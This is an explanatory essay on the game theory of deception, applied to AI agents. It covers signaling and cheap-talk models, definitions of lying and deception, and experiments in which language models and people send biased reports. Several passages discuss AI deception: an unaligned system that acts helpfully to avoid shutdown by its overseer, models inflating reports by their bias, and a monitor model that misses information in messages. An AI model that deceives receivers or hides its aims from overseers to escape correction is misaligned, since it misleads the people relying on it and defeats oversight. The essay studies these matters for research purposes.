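# The game theory of deception between AI agents

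## What counts as deception in a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Much of it deals with parties that know different things. For example, a seller knows the condition of the car, a poker player knows their own hand, and a firm bidding for a contract knows its own costs. An agent can then gain by changing what another agent believes, and economists, biologists and philosophers have built many models of when it will do so and who is harmed by it. The models fit AI agents as well as people or animals. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and may bargain with, report to or buy from other programs. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a simple case in which model A sends a prompt to model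 B, B draws a conclusion that A does not share, and B then acts in A's favor.

Whether that counts as deception is not obvious. Suppose B knows how often A distorts the truth and allows for it. Then B has made no mistake in reasoning, and some theorists conclude that A has not deceived anyone. But B may still end up with the bad car. Much of the disagreement over definitions is about this case, and settling it requires some formal tools.

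### The signaling game

The basic model has two players. A *sender* knows some fact, the *state*, and sends a message. (When the fact is about the sender itself, economists usually speak of the sender's *type*.) A *receiver* does not know the state; it reads the message and then acts. Before the message arrives the receiver has a probability for each state, its *prior*, and the message turns the prior into a *posterior* by Bayes' rule. Write $P(\theta)$ for the prior probability of state $\theta$, and $\sigma(m \mid \theta)$ for the probability that the sender sends message $m$ in that state. The receiver's belief after $m$ is then

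$$\mu(\theta \mid m) = \frac{\sigma(m \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \sigma(m \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

In words: of all the occasions on which the receiver hears $m$, this is the share on which the state really is $\theta$.

In a simple example, a seller has an item that is good with probability 0.4 and bad with probability 0.6. If the item is good, the seller always says "good". If it is bad, the seller says "good" one-third of the time and "bad" otherwise. The reason for lying at that rate depends on the payoffs from lying, but the definitions use only the rate. Out of 100 such sellers, 40 have good items and say "good", 20 have bad items and say "good", and 40 have bad items and say "bad". If a buyer knows these probabilities and hears "good", its belief that the item is good rises from 0.4 to 2/3, because 40 of the 60 sellers who say "good" are telling the truth. If it hears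 "bad", it knows the item is bad.

The usual solution concept for such games, *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, requires both sides to understand each other in this way. It consists of a strategy for each player and a set of beliefs for the receiver. Each strategy must be a best response to the other, given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The rule does not apply to a message the sender never sends, because the formula then gives zero divided by zero. The model does not determine the receiver's belief after such a message, and some verdicts about deception depend on that belief.

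In a *separating* equilibrium, the sender uses different messages in different states, and the receiver learns the state. In a *pooling* equilibrium, the sender sends the same message in every state, and the receiver learns nothing. In a *semi-separating* equilibrium, the messages shift the receiver's belief but don't always settle it; the seller's reports are an example. One game can have all three kinds. For the job-market game, where workers buy education to show their ability, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive a continuum of separating equilibria, a continuum of pooling equilibria, and some semi-separating ones. Whether the sender deceives can differ from one equilibrium to the next, so it is often meaningless to ask whether the sender deceives "in this game".

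### Lies and deceptions

In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Joel Sobel separately defines lying, deceiving and harming, which people often don't distinguish in ordinary speech, and proves how they relate.

Sobel defines lies by assuming a common language, in which every set of states has a message whose accepted meaning is "the state is in this set". A message is a lie if the true state is outside that set, true if the state is inside it, and the *whole truth* if the set contains only that state. The definition doesn't depend on the receiver, so a bad seller's "good" is a lie whether the buyer believes it, discounts it or has stopped listening. Many philosophers would add that a liar must intend to deceive. Sobel leaves intention out, and cites a study by Coleman and Kay that gives him some support. People in the study rated eight stories, and the speaker's belief that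 a statement was false mattered most to whether they called it a lie.

Deception does involve the receiver, or at least the sender's idea of how the receiver will read the message. Roughly, a message is deceptive in a given state if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Formally, $m$ is deceptive in state $\theta$ if there is an available message $n$, after which the receiver still thinks $\theta$ possible, such that

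$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho, \qquad 0 \le p < 1,$$

where $\rho$ is some probability distribution that gives the true state no weight at all. The belief after $m$ is the belief after $n$ with a dose of pure error mixed in. An equivalent test uses odds: compared with $n$, the message $m$ lowers the odds of the true state against at least one other state and raises them against none.

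If the seller's item is bad, the message "bad" would have made the buyer certain of the truth. The message "good" leads the buyer to assign probability 1/3 to the truth and 2/3 to the false state, so the equation holds with $p = 1/3$, and "good" is both a lie and a deception, even though the buyer reasons correctly. If the item is good, the same message produces the same belief but is not deceptive, because the seller has no message that would do better. The buyer still assigns probability 1/3 to the item being bad because sellers with bad items also say "good".

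A lie does not always deceive. If sellers always call good items "bad" and bad items "good", buyers who know this can invert each lie and learn the item's true quality. This example is artificial, but inflated product claims and letters of recommendation work similarly when readers know the usual degree of inflation and subtract it. Sobel notes that this is called *puffery*. He also proves a general version for cheap talk, where messages are free to send and bind nobody. Whenever the receiver responds to messages at all, relabeling them can make the sender lie in some state without changing the action taken in any state. The number of false statements is therefore a poor measure of how much a sender misleads, whether the sender is a salesman or a language model that exaggerates.

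True statements can also deceive. Suppose items come in three equally common grades, top, middle and bottom, and a seller with a bottom-grade item truthfully says "it isn't top grade". A buyer that takes this at face value now puts probability 1/2 on middle and 1/2 on bottom. If the seller had said "bottom grade", the buyer would have been certain of the grade. By Sobel's test the seller has deceived the buyer, even though the statement was true and the buyer knows more than before. Researchers call the use of true statements to mislead *paltering*.

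A receiver that ignores messages cannot be deceived under this test. Its belief is the same after every message, so no message can leave it further from the truth than another. But it also gives up whatever it could gain by listening. Suppose a good item is worth 1 to the buyer, a bad one is worth 0, and the price is 0.5. A buyer that ignores the seller expects an item to be worth 0.4, so it does not buy and gains nothing. A buyer that listens buys whenever it hears "good". Over 100 encounters it pays 30 for 60 items worth 40 in total, a gain of 10, although 20 of those sellers deceived it. Sobel makes the same point about cheap talk generally. The receiver can foresee that the sender will sometimes deceive it and can prevent this only by ceasing to listen, but it is better off listening.

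### Damage and bluffs

Neither definition so far involves harm. Sobel calls a message *damaging* in a given state if another message would have led the receiver to a better action for it in that state. The bad seller's "good" qualifies, because the buyer pays 0.5 for something worthless and would not have bought after hearing "bad". With only two states, a deceptive message always damages the receiver if it changes which action the receiver thinks is best. With three or more, a message can make the true state seem less likely and still lead some receivers to a better choice. Sobel shows that harm follows for every kind of receiver only under a stricter condition, which he calls strong deception: the belief after $n$ must lie on the straight line between the belief after $m$ and certainty about the truth. For harm to follow, the receiver must also have different best actions at the two beliefs.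 If sender and receiver want exactly the same outcomes, no equilibrium message damages the receiver, even if it is deceptive.

Deception seems best defined without reference to harm. A doctor who softens a diagnosis may deceive a patient for the patient's own good. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez shows how including harm in the definition can go wrong. He models sender and receiver as jointly managing a channel, and finds fully cooperative arrangements that would count as deceptive under the philosopher Brian Skyrms's definition, which builds in a gain to the sender at the receiver's expense.

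A *bluff*, finally, is a deceptive message that the sender would have had a positive reason to avoid if the receiver had known the state. In the standard example, a poker player with a weak hand bets heavily and the opponent folds. The player would not have made that bet with its cards face up. A bluff need not involve a lie, since a bet has no accepted meaning in words. The definition gives an odd result when the choice of message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. A seller who calls a bad item "good" is then lying and deceiving but not bluffing, because it would not care what it said to a buyer who already knew the item was bad. If false statements carry even a small penalty, the same claim is a bluff, because the seller would have a reason not to make it to an informed buyer.

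### Can a sender deceive a receiver that knows its strategy?

The main objection is that in equilibrium nobody is wrong. The buyer knows the rate of lying and has adjusted for it. Sobel quotes the economists Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who treat deception as inducing and exploiting false beliefs, and who call such beliefs incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* illustrates the objection with fireflies. A male enters a patch of forest that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator of another species with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2. If only mates flash, a flash means a mate. Then a predator evolves that copies the flash. At first males still take every flash for a mate, so when a predator flashes, the male's probability for a predator falls from 1/6 to zero. Once males have adapted to the false flashes, they take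 a flash to mean a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3, which is the same two-to-one ratio as before the flash.

Sobel's answer is that a rational receiver is right on average but can still be wrong in particular states. In the seller example, the buyer's two possible beliefs, weighted by how often each arises, average to the prior (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.4). No seller can bias that average, but a bad seller can choose which of the two beliefs the buyer will have about this item. Knowing the rate of lying does not tell the buyer whether this seller is lying.

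A reader of the essay made the point with starker numbers. Suppose 98% of people always tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, while the remaining 2% are evil and lie. If you ask a stranger "are you good?" and they say "yes", the chance that they are good rises from 49% to about 96%. If the stranger is a liar, the lie has worked almost perfectly, even though everybody knew the percentages. I see no good sense in which the effect of this lie was "priced in".

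The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis reach the same verdict on such cases in a different way. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2019), they call a signal deceptive if it misleads the receiver and the sender benefits in a way that makes the misleading no accident. A signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. The bad seller's "good" is misleading because it lowers the buyer's probability for the true state from 0.6 to 1/3. Fallis and Lewis also say explicitly that deception should be possible against a receiver that knows about it, as in poker.

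Sobel compares the receiver's belief with the belief another message would have produced, while Fallis and Lewis compare it with the receiver's prior belief. They defend their baseline with the example of a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups, someone lifts an empty one, and the probabilities go from a third each to a half, a half and zero. One false possibility has become more likely, but the observer has clearly learned something. The adapted firefly's flash has the same effect, since it only rules out the empty patch of forest, so Fallis and Lewis accept that the predator's signal is sneaky but not deceptive. They would say the same of the seller who truthfully reports that an item isn't top grade. On Sobel's test, the flash is deceptive if the predator could have sent another signal that males would recognize as a predator's, but not if its only alternative was to stay dark,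 which males read as an empty patch.

Both baselines have problems. Sobel's counts it as deception to withhold a fact that one could credibly have revealed, and most people would not go that far. Measuring from the prior requires a measure of accuracy, and the measures can disagree. Another reader of the firefly essay imagined a seeker whose goal is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses point the right way, and the rest point the opposite way. The goal is north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so it is better informed by a measure that looks only at the true state. But its probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, and its inaccuracy grows from 0.75 to 0.89 by the Brier rule, which adds up the squared errors over all four directions. Sobel's test doesn't require choosing between these measures.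 It classes "south" as deceptive because "north" would have raised the seeker's probability for north to 2/3, and this is surely the right answer about a witness who sends people the wrong way.

Fallis and Lewis have since changed their minds about mimicry. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offer a new account of what a signal means, under which the mimic does mislead the receiver. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, go further and drop the signaling game as the starting point. For them, a trait deceives if its function is to produce the same state in an observer that the thing it copies produces, but with false content. This definition includes a stick insect's appearance, even though the insect sends no message.

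### Adding intention

A different tradition holds that deception must be intentional. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a definition of this kind for AI agents. A structural causal game is a diagram of which variables influence which and what each agent observes, with enough detail to work out what an agent would have done in different circumstances. Under the paper's definition, agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and S does not believe it.

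Belief and intention can be defined through behavior. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have chosen differently if the effect had already been guaranteed. These definitions exclude honest mistakes. A submarine that sends the correct position of a minefield over a noisy channel may cause a false belief without intending to, and a tennis umpire who misjudges a ball believes the wrong call.

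Ward and colleagues' main example is a war game. A signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and either defends or retreats. The target wants to attack only a weak signaler. The signaler earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In one equilibrium, the signaler always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaler defends because it gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. Ward and colleagues count this as deception because the target acts as though the signaler were strong, and a weak signaler would have retreated if it had been sure the target would not attack.

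The three definitions lead to different conclusions here. This is a pooling equilibrium, so seeing the signaler defend leaves the target's belief at 0.9, where it started. By the standard of Fallis and Lewis's 2019 paper, nothing has misled the target. By Sobel's, a weak signaler does deceive, because the target would have learned more from a retreat. That conclusion depends on what the target would believe after a retreat, which Bayes' rule does not determine because no signaler retreats in this equilibrium. In this game, though, the equilibrium requires the target to think a retreating signaler is at least as likely to be weak as strong. Otherwise the target would not attack after a retreat, and weak signalers would retreat.

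### What an observer can check

To establish that an AI agent lied, an observer needs to know what information the agent had, and the agent's messages must have agreed meanings. Experimenters who give the agent its private information can often identify lies from the transcript. Outside the laboratory, a false statement may be an honest mistake. Statements of probability are hard to classify in either setting. Sobel is unsure whether a forecaster lies by announcing a 5% chance of rain when there is good reason to believe the chance is 95%.

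Testing for deception in Sobel's sense requires a model of the receiver, but no access to either agent's internals. With enough repetitions, an observer can estimate how often the sender uses each message in each state, compute what a Bayesian receiver would believe, and apply the test. The actual receiver may not hold those beliefs. If the receiver is a program, an experimenter can at least rerun it with a different message and compare what it does. An observer still can't infer from message frequencies how the receiver would interpret messages the sender never uses.

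Functional definitions replace intention with benefit, which can be observed. Chen and colleagues use a definition of this kind and separate deception from a language model's ordinary fabrications by three signs: the false signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled interventions show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. The earlier *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) also avoids beliefs and intentions. It defines an *incentive* to deceive by comparing the target's decisions with those it would make if it could see the hidden fact. In the paper's example, an AI system is equally likely to share its overseer's aims or not, and always acts helpfully because it loses heavily if the overseer shuts it down. An overseer that could see the system's type would shut down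 the unaligned one, so the system has an incentive to deceive. The definition is very broad, and also covers a system that denies someone access to information the system itself does not have.

Intention is the hardest to establish. The natural experiment is to guarantee the sender what it wants and see whether it still sends the false message. This works in the war game, where a weak signaler would rather retreat. It fails for a seller that cares about its message only for its effect on the sale. Once the sale is guaranteed, the seller has no reason to prefer either message, so its choice reveals nothing about why it lied before. Ward and colleagues concede more generally that behavior may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions. Some researchers turn instead to the reasoning that language models write out before they answer, and treat it as a record of what the model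 believes and intends. Chen and colleagues are uncertain whether such text amounts to genuine intention.

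## How much truth survives when messages cost nothing?

The definitions of lying and deception apply to any strategy a sender might use, but they don't predict which one it will choose. That depends heavily on what messages cost. Most advice, like much of what AI agents write to each other, is cheap talk, which is free to send and backed by no proof. A sender can therefore lie for free when it would gain by lying, which gives the receiver a reason to stop listening. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that some truth still gets through if their interests overlap enough, but only in rough categories, which get rougher as the interests diverge.

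### A sender that wants a little more

Suppose a sales agent knows how much storage a customer needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the customer's purchasing agent decides how much to buy. The purchasing agent wants to buy exactly what the customer needs. The sales agent wants it to buy slightly more, but not far more, since a customer with a hugely oversized order would cancel. Write $\theta$ for the state (here, the customer's need), $a$ for the amount bought, and $b$ for the extra amount the sender wants, its *bias*. All values of $\theta$ are equally likely, both agents know $b$, and each agent's loss is the squared distance from its ideal:

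$$L_R = (a-\theta)^2, \qquad L_S = (a-\theta-b)^2.$$

Full honesty is not an equilibrium. If the receiver believed every number, a sender with $\theta = 0.5$ and $b = 0.12$ would report 0.62 and get the order it wants. If the receiver anticipated this and subtracted 0.12, the sender would report 0.74, and so on.

Coarser reports can survive. Suppose the sender says only which of $N$ intervals contains $\theta$, with boundaries $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$. A receiver that knows only the interval does best by choosing its midpoint, so the sender can bring about just $N$ different orders, $a_1$ to $a_N$. Now take a sender whose state is exactly on a boundary, $t_j$. It must be indifferent between the order for the interval below and the order for the interval above. If it strictly preferred the larger order, so would senders just below the boundary, and they would claim to be above it.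 Its ideal order, $t_j + b$, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

$$t_j + b = \frac{a_j + a_{j+1}}{2} = \frac{t_{j-1} + 2t_j + t_{j+1}}{4}.$$

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1} - t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b.$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. High claims have to be vaguer than low ones because a sender is tempted to make high claims falsely.

If the first interval has length $\ell_1$, the lengths add up to $N\ell_1 + 2bN(N-1)$, which must equal 1. So

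$$\ell_1 = \frac{1 - 2bN(N-1)}{N}.$$

This is positive only if $N(N-1) < 1/(2b)$, and the largest $N$ that satisfies the condition is

$$N^* = \left\lceil -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + \frac{2}{b}}\, \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria have this interval structure for a much wider class of preferences. Their existence proof contained some errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired without changing the theorem.

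With $b = 0.12$, at most two intervals are possible, with lengths 0.26 and 0.74. The receiver orders 0.13 after the low message and 0.63 after the high one. A sender at the boundary, 0.26, wants 0.38, which is halfway between the two orders. A sender at 0.5 wants 0.62 and happens to get 0.63. A sender at 0.9 also gets 0.63, and has no credible way to show that its customer needs more.

With $b = 0.08$, there can be at most three intervals, with lengths of about 0.013, 0.333 and 0.653. Only one sender in 75 falls in the lowest interval. Even a bias of 0.01, one percent of the scale, allows at most seven intervals.

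Two intervals are possible only if $b < 0.25$. At $b = 0.25$ the lower interval shrinks to nothing, because a sender at 0 wants 0.25, which is halfway between orders of 0 and 0.5, and every other sender prefers 0.5. When $b$ is 0.25 or more, only *babbling* is possible, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, even though both sides still agree that customers with greater needs should get larger orders.

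Babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias, including zero, because the sender has no reason to be informative when the receiver isn't listening, and the receiver has no reason to listen to uninformative messages. There is also an equilibrium for each number of intervals up to $N^*$. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the sender learns the state. That is a reason to expect agents to settle on that equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

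The sender is worse off because the receiver can't fully trust it. The receiver's expected loss is $\sum_j \ell_j^3/12$. For $b = 0.12$, this is about 0.035 with two intervals, compared with 0.083 under babbling and zero if the receiver knew the state. A rational receiver's errors average out to zero, so the sender can't push the receiver's action upward on average, and the sender's expected loss is the receiver's loss plus $b^2$. The sender therefore loses 0.098 under babbling, 0.050 with two intervals and 0.014 under full honesty. It would do better to promise honesty before learning the state, but once it knew the state it would want to break the promise, and a receiver that foresees this won't rely on it.

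### Vague but honest

Sobel points out that any equilibrium outcome of this game can arise from a sender that never lies but leaves out part of the truth. In the two-interval case, the sender truthfully says either "the need is below 0.26" or "the need is above 0.26".

The sender also doesn't need to deceive in Sobel's sense, because no other message would bring the receiver closer to the truth. For a sender at 0.5, the only other message the receiver distinguishes is "below 0.26", which would rule out the true state. Saying "exactly 0.5" wouldn't help, because if the receiver believed it, senders at 0.38, who want an order of 0.5, would say it too. So in equilibrium the receiver takes "exactly 0.5" to mean only "above 0.26". Information is lost because the receiver can't trust precise claims, even if nobody misleads it.

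There are exceptions, depending on how the receiver interprets messages it never expects to hear. Suppose it takes any unexpected message as proof that the state is 0. A sender at 0 could then reveal the state, but the receiver would order 0. The sender wants an order of 0.12 and gets 0.13 by sending the usual low message, so it sends that instead, which counts as deception under Sobel's test.

A truthful but vague message can also hurt the receiver. If the need is 0.3, the sender truthfully says "above 0.26" and the receiver orders 0.63. The low message would have led it to order 0.13, which is closer to the need. The same is true for every need between 0.26 and 0.38. Overall, the receiver is still better off listening, as the buyer in the earlier example was.

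Lies can produce the same outcomes. Sobel describes a result he proved with Navin Kartik for games in which messages have a natural order and both sides respect it, so that higher states never lead to lower messages and higher messages never lead to lower actions. Suppose we repeatedly remove any strategy if another always does at least as well and sometimes does better. Once no more can be removed, the remaining sender strategies use only the highest messages in the language. If those messages are claims about the state, every sender exaggerates without fooling the receiver.

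Messages are informative in the storage example only because a sender whose customer needs 0.1 prefers an order of 0.13 to one of 0.63, as the receiver does. In pure conflict, the sender loses whatever the receiver gains, so they have no such shared preference. The receiver can always ignore the messages, so it never does worse than it would with no information. The sender can hold the receiver to that same level by choosing its messages without regard to the state, so neither can do better than it would under babbling.

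Messages can become uninformative even when the sender doesn't want to hurt the receiver. The seller of good and bad items described earlier wants a sale whatever the quality. If lying carries no penalty and saying "good" sells better than saying "bad", every seller says "good". The buyer's belief then stays at 0.4, so at a price of 0.5 it buys nothing. Cheap talk alone can't sustain the mixture of truth and lies in that example.

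### What language models say in the sender's place

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had language models play the sender in this game. In each prompt, they gave the model the state to six decimal places, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message to the receiver, without explanation. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. One version of the prompt just described the game, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one stressed that accurate and honest communication is important. Every model saw the same 200 random states for each combination of bias and prompt version.

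The researchers first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They then added four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Including follow-up tests, they made 39,569 calls. They excluded Llama from the pooled results because it broke the required format in 16.4% of its calls, above the 10% limit they had set in advance.

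The researchers fitted a statistical rule, called a *decoder*, to estimate the state from each message, rather than having a second model play the receiver. They then divided the scale into twenty equal bins and computed the *normalized mutual information* between the states and the estimates. This measure is 0 if the messages reveal nothing and 1 if they always reveal the right bin.

| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
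|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, which fits the theory, but they always revealed far more than any equilibrium permits. They weren't honest in the ordinary sense, because a model typically added its bias to the state and announced the sum. With a state of 0.5 and a bias of 0.12, for example, it would announce 0.62. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports across all three prompts were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias, so the models must have been adding the bias even when the prompt stressed honesty. Telling them to maximize their payoff instead made almost no difference to how much they revealed.

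### An exaggeration the receiver can undo

If "0.62" is a claim about the state, it is a lie. It could also be a recommendation to choose 0.62, which would be an honest statement of what the sender wants. The prompts didn't specify which. Even if it is a lie, a receiver that knows the bias and the sender's habit can subtract 0.12 and recover the state exactly, so by Sobel's test the lie doesn't deceive the receiver.

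The lie doesn't help the sender either. The receiver chooses $\theta$, so the sender loses $b^2$, as it would have by reporting the truth. Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured losses close to this. At a bias of 0.12, the median was 0.0163, compared with a $b^2$ of 0.0144.

A receiver that takes the number literally chooses 0.62, which is the sender's ideal. The sender now loses nothing and the receiver loses $b^2$. This is a clear case of deception, because the receiver is certain of a false state when "0.5" would have made it certain of the true one. Whether the same message is harmless puffery or successful deception therefore depends on how the receiver interprets it. A selfish sender that expects the receiver to believe the number should add the bias.

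Even so, a literal receiver can do better than a fully rational one. At a bias of 0.12, the literal receiver loses 0.014, while a rational receiver in the most informative equilibrium loses 0.035, because a modest, constant exaggeration does less damage than strategic vagueness. The literal receiver would do better to ignore the messages only if the bias exceeded about 0.29.

The exaggeration does not stay at $b$, because the sender's best reply to a receiver that subtracts $b$ is to add $2b$. The inflation can settle down when lying itself lowers the sender's payoff, as in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. In that model, the sender almost always claims a higher type than its own and the receiver discounts the claim, so a sender that told the truth would be taken for a lower type than it is.

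A receiver must also know the bias to subtract it. A purchasing agent that doesn't know whether the sales agent earns a commission can't tell whether "0.62" means 0.62 or 0.5. The benchmark's decoder had a large advantage because the researchers fitted it separately for each model and bias, using messages paired with the true states. Few real receivers have such data. The high information scores measure how much a well-calibrated reader could extract from the messages, and a newcomer might extract much less.

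### Can the models find the equilibrium?

Models might reveal so much because they can't work out the equilibrium, or because they don't tend to play it even when they can. To separate these explanations, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models that the equilibrium consists of ordered intervals and how many there are, but not where the boundaries were. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. Without the hint, none of the reasoning models played the equilibrium, although they correctly stated both sides' ideal actions in 41 of 45 test questions.

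The formula for this version of the game is standard, so the models may have remembered it from their training data. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the prompt overstated the number of intervals by two. No equilibrium has that many intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35% of its messages, so it was at least sometimes doing more than following instructions. GPT-5.5 almost never did, and tended to write labels that fitted the false count, such as "Interval 9". Its success with the correct hint may therefore have come from filling in a pattern for whatever number it was given.

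Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models are able to play the equilibrium but not inclined to. This seems right as a description of what the models did, but the game gave them no reason to do otherwise. Against a decoder that learns any consistent code, the sender's loss is $b^2$ for a precise report, and $b^2$ plus the receiver's loss from the vagueness for a vague one. The hint raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The researchers acknowledge this problem and propose next testing a setting where vagueness benefits the sender. It's also hard to infer a lack of strategic intent from the models' usual behavior, because a model that hoped to fool a trusting receiver would send the same messages.

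An error in the analysis at first hid the models' success with the hint. The original decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from that number to the state. This works for bare numbers, but models that had received the hint wrote messages like "Interval 7" or "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", and the decoder put 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named a correct interval in 80% of its messages, but the decoder found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. The researchers then changed the decoder to convert each stated interval to its midpoint and treat labels as categories, which gave six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium's seven and 0.53.

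They had also made a mistake in the method for counting intervals, so it could never return more than two. A simple search of the message text for correct intervals, with no fitted model, exposed the decoder's failure. Another decoder, which used only numerical representations of each message's meaning, made even the plain numerical reports look almost like babbling. Anyone who monitors AI agents' messages through a second model could miss information in the same way.

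### People overcommunicate too

Human senders also reveal more than equilibrium predicts. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students at UCLA play a version of the game with five possible states (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) and actions from 1 to 9. The sender wanted an action above the true state by a bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. At the largest bias, babbling is the only equilibrium. The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with the students' correlations.

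| Bias | State and message: predicted | State and message: actual | State and action: predicted | State and action: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

As with the language models, messages became less informative as interests diverged, but they stayed more informative than the theory predicts except at the smallest bias. Many students also exaggerated by the amount of their bias. At a bias of 4, 44% of "5" messages came from senders in state 1.

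More informative messages did not reliably lead to better decisions. At biases of 1.2 and 2, the receivers' actions followed the state less closely than they would have in equilibrium. Cai and Wang attribute this to a mismatch between types of player. Some senders told the truth while others exaggerated by adding their bias, and some receivers believed the message while others subtracted the bias. Receivers who believed an exaggerated message chose too high an action, and those who subtracted the bias from a true message chose too low an action. The language models act like the exaggerating senders, and the benchmark's decoder acts like a receiver who subtracts the bias, except that it always has correct information about the sender's type.

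At a bias of 4, receivers earned 65.8 points on average, less than the 71.6 they could have expected from ignoring the messages and always choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium. So at least in this condition, senders were more truthful than equilibrium predicts, but they exaggerated enough, and receivers trusted them enough, for senders to profit at the receivers' expense. Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds.

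One possible explanation is that experiments usually make people send a number. "Somewhere above 0.26" is easy to write in words but hard to express as a single number. Minozzi and Woon (2025) tested this in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, with 74 subjects and states from −100 to 100. Half the groups chose a number on a slider, and the others could type anything. The sender wanted an action 40 or 80 above the state. On a scale from 0 to 1 these biases are 0.2 and 0.4, so the smaller bias allows two intervals and the larger allows only babbling.

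Free text made people more informative. The correlation between state and action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. Of the typed messages, 72% gave a precise figure and only 4% gave an interval. Another 11% had nothing to do with the game, such as "Rainy days are not fun". Text raised the players' earnings, mostly those of the senders. The language models could also have written anything that fitted in a short message, and they mostly wrote numbers.

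However, people exaggerate less consistently than the models do. The models' reports rose one for one with the state, so a receiver could recover the state by subtracting a constant. In Minozzi and Woon's experiment, the numbers people sent rose by only 0.16 to 0.87 for each unit of the state, depending on the condition. The slider's upper limit of 100 probably accounts for part of this, since a sender with a high state had no room to add 80. But the researchers also describe senders who kept to one tactic for several rounds and then abruptly switched to another, and a receiver can't correct for such switches by subtracting a constant.

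Some economists have explained overcommunication by a dislike of lying or by concern for the other player. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested whether these preferences or mistaken beliefs about the opponent better explain it. In the main game the state is Blue or Green, and in equilibrium the receiver learns nothing and takes a safe action that gives both players 50. A sender in state Blue earns 80 if the receiver believes the message, so a sender who expects to be believed does better by telling the truth. Subjects played in teams of two and exchanged written advice, which let the researchers see what each subject expected from the other side.

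Most truthful senders were doing what was best for themselves given what they expected of the receiver, but their expectations were not the ones equilibrium requires. How truthful people were in a separate task with no receiver did little to predict how truthful they were in the game. Subjects also knew in each round whether it would count toward their opponent's pay, and behaved much the same either way, so kindness probably explains little of their honesty. Senders who tell the truth because of such expectations could stop once they learned that their receivers were more suspicious, or more gullible, than they had thought.

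## When is deception part of an equilibrium?

In a cheap-talk equilibrium, a seller can't lie a third of the time, but this can happen in equilibrium if lying is penalized or takes work. For example, the seller might have to pay a fine, sometimes pay a refund, or forge an inspection report.

### A seller who lies a third of the time

Suppose a share $p$ of sellers have good items and lose nothing by saying so. A bad seller gains 1 if the buyer trusts its claim and buys, and nothing otherwise. It loses $k$ by saying "good", whether or not the buyer believes it. The buyer trusts the claim only if it assigns a probability of at least $\tau$ to the item being good. If the buyer cares only about its average gain and values a good item at 1 and a bad one at 0, $\tau$ is the price.

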